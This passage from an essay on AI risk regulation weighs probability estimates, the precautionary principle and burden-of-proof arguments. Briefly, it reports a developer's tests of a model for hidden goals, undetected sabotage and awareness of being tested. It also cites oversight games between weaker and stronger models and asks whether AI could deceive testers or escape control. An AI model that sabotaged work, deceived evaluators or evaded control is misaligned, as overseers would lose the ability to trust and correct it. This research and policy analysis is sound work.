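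Anthropic had evidence for that rating. Its researchers looked for signs of hidden goals in the model's behaviour and internal workings, tested whether it could carry out sabotage unnoticed, and considered how well the company's monitoring would catch it. They concluded that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it was not good enough at deception to make their evidence worthless. METR, an independent research group that tests AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with the rating but disputed some of the reasoning. One of its concerns was that the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

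Outsiders can examine the reasons for the rating, and an independent group has done so. But nobody can compare "very low but not negligible" with one in a million, and later events are unlikely to show that the rating was wrong. It is also unclear how much worse the test results would have to be before "very low" became "low".

A developer could use bands of probability instead. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which rates the likelihood of threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a five-point scale. Its lowest band covers everything below 0.2%. A band is more informative than a word, but this one includes both a risk of one in 600 and a risk of one in a billion.

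### Asking developers for a number

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced system before they build one. He named this figure the Compton constant, after the physicist who set a limit of three in a million for the atomic bomb. Tegmark argued that it is not enough for a company to say it feels good about the risk.

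*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is an early attempt to calculate the risk of losing control of an AI system. It uses four games in which a weaker AI model tries to supervise or outwit a stronger one to estimate how the weaker model's chances fall as the gap in ability grows. At a gap that would give the weaker player about a 9% score in chess, the weaker model succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three. Anyone can repeat the method, unlike most estimates of the risk of losing control. But failing to catch a stronger model in a game is very different from losing control of one in a company, which can restrict the model's access or switch it off.

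A common objection is that companies would produce artificially low figures. Koessler and colleagues take this seriously, because a company that must stay below a limit has an incentive to choose favourable assumptions, and with so much uncertainty it can usually defend them. If an accident requires five things to go wrong, a company that halves its estimate of each probability lowers the estimated probability of the accident by a factor of 32, and each estimate could still look reasonable.

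They suggest that regulators check the figures or require outside assessors. A company could also ask different people about different steps, so that nobody knows what total their answer will produce. This would make it harder to aim for a particular result, but assessors who have to keep the company happy might still favour it in their estimates. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers build the risk model, independent experts audit it, and the regulator compares the result with a limit set in advance. Participants at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues warned against letting the same organisation advise a developer and later audit it. They also thought that developers would need some legal protection, because a company could be sued for revealing a danger before it has a remedy.

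A company under pressure to report a convenient number could just as easily call the risk "very low", which would leave its critics no calculation to inspect. A number is harder to misuse if the company must also publish the estimates used to calculate it. A regulator could ask for a forecast of something common, such as unauthorised actions per million tasks, and compare it with the records a few months after release. If that forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, the company would have trouble defending its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

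## Whether regulators should wait for a science-based probability

Nobody has yet produced a probability of an AI catastrophe that passes most of the tests for a science-based estimate, and regulators have to decide what to do in the meantime. Some writers think a government should not restrict AI until somebody can justify the probability behind the restriction. Others reply that waiting is also a decision, and a dangerous one when the possible harm is very large. People had much the same argument earlier about chemicals and pollution, and worked out several rules for acting without a reliable probability.

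### The duty to justify a restriction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that acts on a forecaster's probability has to be able to explain the number to people, because they cannot ignore a law. That explanation has to come from the forecaster. They contrast this with someone who publishes odds on a horse race, who owes nobody an explanation because anyone can ignore the odds. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

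They think an explanation matters most when a policy is expensive and some people bear much more of the cost than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly. Suppose a small company that builds its products on open models asks why it has to give them up. The honest answer would be that expert estimates of the risk differ widely, and that nobody could derive an estimate from data or a tested theory. The company seems to have little reason to accept that answer.

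An unjustified number can also lead to extreme policies if officials use it in a cost-benefit analysis. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths, which might seem to justify stopping AI development. If the true risk is 0.01%, that death toll is 100 times too high. Some people also count everyone who might be born in the future, and then almost any probability would seem to justify stopping. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because the reward is infinite.

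They still want governments to act, and they favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. For cheaper measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, they think it matters less whether every reasonable person accepts the forecast. One reader of the essay asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. This is a fair addition, because a measure can be worth having at every level of risk but far too weak if the risk is 10%.

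In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) objects that the principle about controversial beliefs would invalidate a large share of existing law if courts took it seriously. The benzene limit is an example. A reasonable scientist could believe that low doses of benzene do no harm, but the Supreme Court still lets OSHA make protective assumptions that reputable scientists support.

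Narayanan and Kapoor could reply by demanding only that the people a law restricts be able to inspect and challenge the reasons for it. OSHA met that demand in 1987, when companies could dispute the leukaemia studies and the dose-response curve. A survey median does not meet it, because it provides no calculation to dispute. This version of their argument seems better, since most safety law would meet the demand. But it would also allow some restrictions on AI that do not depend on a probability of extinction, such as a capability threshold for help with biological weapons.

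### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that institutions already adjust their standards to how bad each kind of mistake would be. An emergency room admits many people who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

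Narayanan and Kapoor think the state has to justify a restriction on AI, much as it has to justify a conviction. Price thinks that anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction has to meet a very high standard, as a doctor does before dismissing chest pain. He criticises the journal *Nature* for a 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that *Nature* could not have had enough expertise to be that certain when leading AI researchers disagreed.

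Price also suggests a rough limit for acceptable risk. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He would allow at most that level of risk for an AI that threatens the species. The practised forecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times higher, but the comparison is loose because Price does not specify whether a flight corresponds to a year of AI development, a new model or the whole technology.

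A regulator may have to decide before a science-based probability is available, and Price sees no alternative to rough expert judgement when a choice cannot be avoided. The night before *Challenger*'s last flight, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied its booster seals, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Their managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. A NASA official asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?", and the managers overruled the engineers. Nobody could have calculated a science-based probability of a seal failure by morning.

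The example supports Price, but delaying a launch is a much smaller sacrifice than halting AI development. The engineers had also designed the part they were worried about, and Price accepts that AI experts have no such direct knowledge of a system that does not exist yet. His principle is most convincing as a rule about what to investigate and discuss. A government could fund research into a one-in-10,000 risk of extinction without thinking that the risk justifies a ban.

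If tiny probabilities matter whenever the disaster is large enough, somebody could block any activity by inventing a terrible enough consequence. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The second part will not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject those probabilities.

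### Choosing by the worst case

Tokson recommends the maximin rule, which doesn't require probabilities. A government using it compares the worst outcome of each policy and picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks this is appropriate when a technology creates a real risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the costs and benefits. In 2024 he saw SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier AI, as a small step in the right direction. The governor vetoed it later that year.

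Tokson supports the claim that the risk is real with a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, that was true for only some versions of the question, and the median for others was 5%. Tokson also concedes that regulation may be unjustified if its costs outweigh its benefits. This is sensible, but a government that compares them has to consider how likely the worst case is, so it is no longer using maximin.

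Maximin can also give odd advice. Suppose a restriction would reduce the damage from a dangerous technology only slightly.

| | If the technology is harmless | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Permit it | gain of 100 | loss of 60 |
| Restrict it | 0 | loss of 50 |

Under maximin, the government should restrict the technology, because a loss of 50 is better than a loss of 60. Under another rule, minimax regret, it should choose the option that could leave it least far behind the best choice. Restricting a harmless technology would leave it 100 worse off than permitting it, while permitting a dangerous one would leave it 10 worse off than restricting it, so under this rule the government should permit the technology. The philosopher Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that different writers have used each of these rules to interpret the precautionary principle,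 although the two can conflict.

The rules would usually agree about a restriction that prevented human extinction. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, limits maximin to cases in which nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, it costs very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel replies that almost any rule would recommend the precaution in such an easy case. Stopping AI development is far from such a case, because it would be very expensive and Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction.

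### A plausible mechanism in place of a probability

Defenders of precaution often ask for a credible account of how the harm could happen, but not for its probability. The precautionary principle has more than 20 definitions, and *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) ranks three of them by strictness.

| Version | Source | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rio Declaration, 1992 | Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
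| Strong | Wingspread Statement by scientists, lawyers and activists, 1998 | Precautions against threats of harm even if science has not fully established cause and effect, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
| Super-strong | Senate testimony by the president of Friends of the Earth, 2002 | No activity with an uncertain risk of significant damage until science shows that the damage will not occur |

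Under the strong interpretation that Steel discusses, any serious environmental hazard calls for precaution if it is scientifically plausible. A regulator can apply this test before any accidents have happened. The test would exclude the pencil that might end the world, since there is no known mechanism by which it could. For AI, a regulator could ask whether systems ever deceive the people who test them, and whether they have the skills to escape human control. Researchers can investigate both questions without assigning a probability to extinction.

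A plausible risk may still be extremely small. A regulator who acted on plausibility alone would have to ban the orange dye from the 1987 cosmetics case, despite its risk of at most one in 19 billion. Sandin and colleagues, among others, have therefore proposed a de minimis condition, under which the evidence for a hazard must meet a fixed standard before the precautionary principle applies.

Steel argues that this does not solve the principle's main problem, which is that precautions can also be harmful. If the evidence for those harms also meets the standard, then under the principle regulators should both take the precaution and avoid it. The phase-out of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, raised this problem. Kaivanto notes that some replacements were toxic to laboratory animals, and that some cost many times as much, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The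 replacements may also have added to global warming.

Sandin answers that a precaution always concerns a particular danger. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the growth of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel rejects this because someone setting antibiotic policy has no good reason to ignore resistance. He finds proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the size of the risk, more promising, although he thinks its supporters have left it too vague.

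The same conflict arises with AI, because a long pause could plausibly delay new medicines. A regulator can use plausibility to decide which risks to examine. But when both action and inaction could plausibly do harm, someone has to judge which harm is more likely and how bad each would be, and that requires the rough probabilities that the plausibility test was supposed to avoid.

### Proof of safety

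The super-strong version requires a level of certainty that hardly any new technology could meet. Kaivanto compares this standard with proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial, which legal scholars have equated with a probability above 99%. Literal proof that damage will not occur would require a probability of 100%.

Some opponents of precaution want the opposite rule. Adam Thierer, who popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation", would generally allow new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. In 2019 two writers at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, recommended a similar approach to AI. When nobody can estimate a risk well, the choice between these rules determines the outcome in advance.

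A less extreme rule would make the developer show that the risk is probably below a stated threshold. The regulator would then have to decide how much certainty to require.

### How certain a tiny probability has to be

Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, think that this question causes serious trouble for anyone who combines precaution with a de minimis line. Suppose a toxicologist estimates that a substance has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving someone cancer, but there is only a 1% chance that the estimate is correct. Nobody should call this risk negligible. But if we multiply the two probabilities, we get

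0.01 × 0.000000001 = 0.00000000001

or one in 100 billion. The less we trust the estimate, the safer the substance appears. We could instead multiply the 1% by the probability that the substance is safe, which gives about 0.01. Now doubt makes the substance look more dangerous, as it should, but Carter and Peterson see no principled reason to prefer this calculation.

Keeping the two probabilities separate does not work well either. Suppose a risk counts as negligible if its estimated probability is below one in a million and we are at least 95% confident in that estimate. A substance with an estimate just below one in a million and 95% confidence would pass, while one with an estimate of one in a trillion and 94.9% confidence would fail, although the second is almost certainly safer.

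In *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, Steglich-Petersen argues that there is good reason to calculate the probability that an activity is safe, because many versions of the precautionary principle require the developer to show safety. He also points out that doubt does not automatically raise a risk. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of thunderstorms but may be for the wrong city, the true chance in your city could be higher or lower. Doubt raises the risk only if we start by assuming danger, and he thinks the developer's burden of proof justifies this assumption.

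In a reply with the same title as their first paper, Carter and Peterson object that the burden of proof determines only who must supply the information, and that a developer could meet it by calculating the probability of either safety or harm. They also ask why developers should bear the burden, since the idea's popularity does not show that it is right.

They are right that the burden of proof does not tell anyone how to combine probabilities, but the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to particle colliders does, because it also counts the chance of harm if the estimate is wrong. If the substance has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing cancer when the toxicologist is wrong, the total is

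(0.01 × 0.000000001) + (0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. The probability of safety is one minus this figure, so it no longer matters which of the two we calculate. Carter and Peterson's first multiplication leaves out the second term, as if a wrong estimate meant no risk at all. The other multiplication treats harm as certain whenever the estimate is wrong. They claim that any plausible way of combining the probabilities will lead to the same conflict, but this one does not.

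Steglich-Petersen's idea is useful for the remaining problem of choosing the one-in-10,000 figure. A regulator could assume a pessimistic figure and let the developer argue for a lower one. Carter and Peterson suggest another starting point in their reply, where they claim, without giving data, that the great majority of risks that reach public debate are not negligible.

They also ask whether a worse disaster should lower the standard of evidence. If the standard stays the same, a regulator would need equally strong evidence against a reactor that might kill ten people and one that might kill ten billion. Lowering it requires somebody to decide how bad the disaster would be, and a construction company and a conservation agency will disagree about the loss of a species of salmon. Steglich-Petersen replies that governments already settle such conflicts through politics. People should disagree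 less about human extinction, since everyone would die, but they still disagree about how much they would lose from a ban on AI.

### One system or all of them

The splitting objection to de minimis rules also applies to precaution. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, commenting on Cappelen and colleagues' *AI Survival Stories*, argues that the precautionary principle may not require, or even permit, a ban on dangerous AI. A regulator who assesses one AI system at a time sees a very small risk and large benefits, and so has little reason to stop it, while a legislature that considers all such systems together may well decide to be cautious.

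Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle does not specify which of these assessments officials should make. She expects politicians to focus on the short term, as many have done with climate change. Some risks may also grow gradually as more institutions come to depend on connected AI systems, without any single decision looking dangerous. Banks became fragile in a similar way before the financial crisis of 2008. She suggests that governments test how well the whole system would withstand a shock, as central banks now do with stress tests.

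### How much evidence is enough

Kaivanto's model combines several of these considerations in one formula. A study gives a technology a score. Harmless technologies have an average score of 0, harmful ones have a higher average, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages, called the discriminability, *d*, measures how well science can tell harmful technologies from harmless ones. The regulator restricts a technology if its score is above a cut-off.

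The regulator can make two mistakes, restricting something harmless (a false alarm) or permitting something harmful (a missed harm). Let *p* be the prior probability that the technology is harmful, and let *R* be the cost of a missed harm divided by the cost of a false alarm. The cut-off that keeps expected costs lowest is

cut-off = (1/*d*) × [ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) − ln(*R*) + *d*²/2]

Suppose that science is weak, with *d* = 0.5, and that a missed harm is 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm. With a prior probability of 1%, the cut-off is

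2 × (4.60 − 6.91 + 0.125) = −4.4

and with a prior of one in a million it is

2 × (13.82 − 6.91 + 0.125) = 14.1

| Prior probability of harm | Cut-off | Harmless technologies restricted | Harmful technologies restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.4 | nearly all | nearly all |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 in a million | 14.1 | practically none | practically none |

A cutoff score of −4.4 is so far below both averages that nearly any result leads to a restriction, and a cutoff of 14.1 is so far above them that no realistic result does. In both cases the regulator might as well not do the study. A score of 2, which looks worrying, would raise a prior of 1% only to about 2.4%, and a prior of one in a million to 2.4 in a million. A restriction becomes worthwhile at a risk of about one in 1,000, so the first probability stays above that threshold and the second stays below it.

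With better science, people with very different priors would usually reach the same decision. If *d* is 5, the cut-off is 2.0 for a regulator with a prior of 1% and 3.9 for one with a prior of one in a million. The first restricts 99.8% of harmful technologies and the second restricts 87%. Both permit at least 97% of harmless ones.

Research on extinction from AI is much closer to the first case. The available studies can hardly help us tell whether advanced AI would kill everyone, and people disagree about the prior by several orders of magnitude. The result therefore depends mainly on the prior, and a demand for a science-based probability amounts to a demand for better discriminability. That demand is reasonable, but regulators can still apply the formula while they wait, and it may support restricting AI.

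Scientists usually set their standard of proof so that only 5% of harmless cases give a false alarm, whatever the consequences of an error. In the model, a regulator who waited for that standard to be met would permit about 87% of harmful technologies when *d* = 0.5. Kaivanto sees the precautionary principle as a patch for this mismatch between scientific convention and what regulators need.

Kaivanto also concludes that a de minimis line must depend on the costs of error. If a missed harm is a million times as costly as a false alarm, the cut-off for a prior of one in a million falls from 14.1 to 0.25, and the risk is no longer negligible. This is Price's principle in mathematical form. But if *R* is infinite, the regulator always restricts, regardless of the evidence or how small the risk is, which is Pascal's problem again. He therefore requires both costs to be finite.

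He does not expect regulators to apply the formula mechanically, because interest groups will dispute every input. People who do not trust the science at all will in effect set *d* to zero and rely on their own views of the probability and the costs. General-purpose AI is especially difficult because it has too many uses for anyone to list all the possible costs. For narrower products he favours regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product on a limited scale under supervision. In May 2024 the UK's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices. A small trial limits the damage from a missed harm, and the regulator can learn from the results.

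### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about who has the burden of proof. Price places it on people who dismiss a catastrophic risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict others. These positions are partly compatible, because a government could take the risk of extinction seriously enough to fund research, require safety tests and prepare for emergencies, and still ask for stronger evidence before it bans anything. They conflict when useful evidence may come too late to act on, which is when Price's argument is strongest.

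People also disagree about whether permitting a technology needs its own justification. Many philosophers think the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. Steel points out that this does not favour regulation, although some defenders of precaution had hoped it would. Regulation is a government action, so any harm it causes would breach the stronger duty, while protecting the public falls under the weaker one. That gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. But developers also have a duty not to harm people. Someone who lives with the risk from an AI system could ask why the state allows a company to impose it. "Nobody can estimate the risk" is no better an answer for her than for the small company that lost its open models.

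The cost of a measure, and how easily a government can reverse it, may matter more than either of these principles. Kaivanto describes economic research on irreversible choices, such as building on wilderness. If people expect to learn more later, it is worth giving up some benefit now to keep the choice open. A government can lift a temporary limit on a new AI model, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The argument is weaker for a long ban, because the deaths of people waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped to find are also irreversible.

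Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A ban that would certainly prevent it costs $1 trillion, so the ban is worthwhile only if the probability of the catastrophe is above 10%. A reporting rule costs $10 million and would prevent the catastrophe in only one case out of 100. It is worthwhile if the probability is above

$10 million / (0.01 × $10 trillion) = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Somebody who puts the probability at 3% and somebody who puts it at 0.38% should both reject this ban and accept this reporting rule, so they do not need to settle their disagreement first. They do need to agree roughly on how well each measure would work, and for AI those figures are mostly guesses too.
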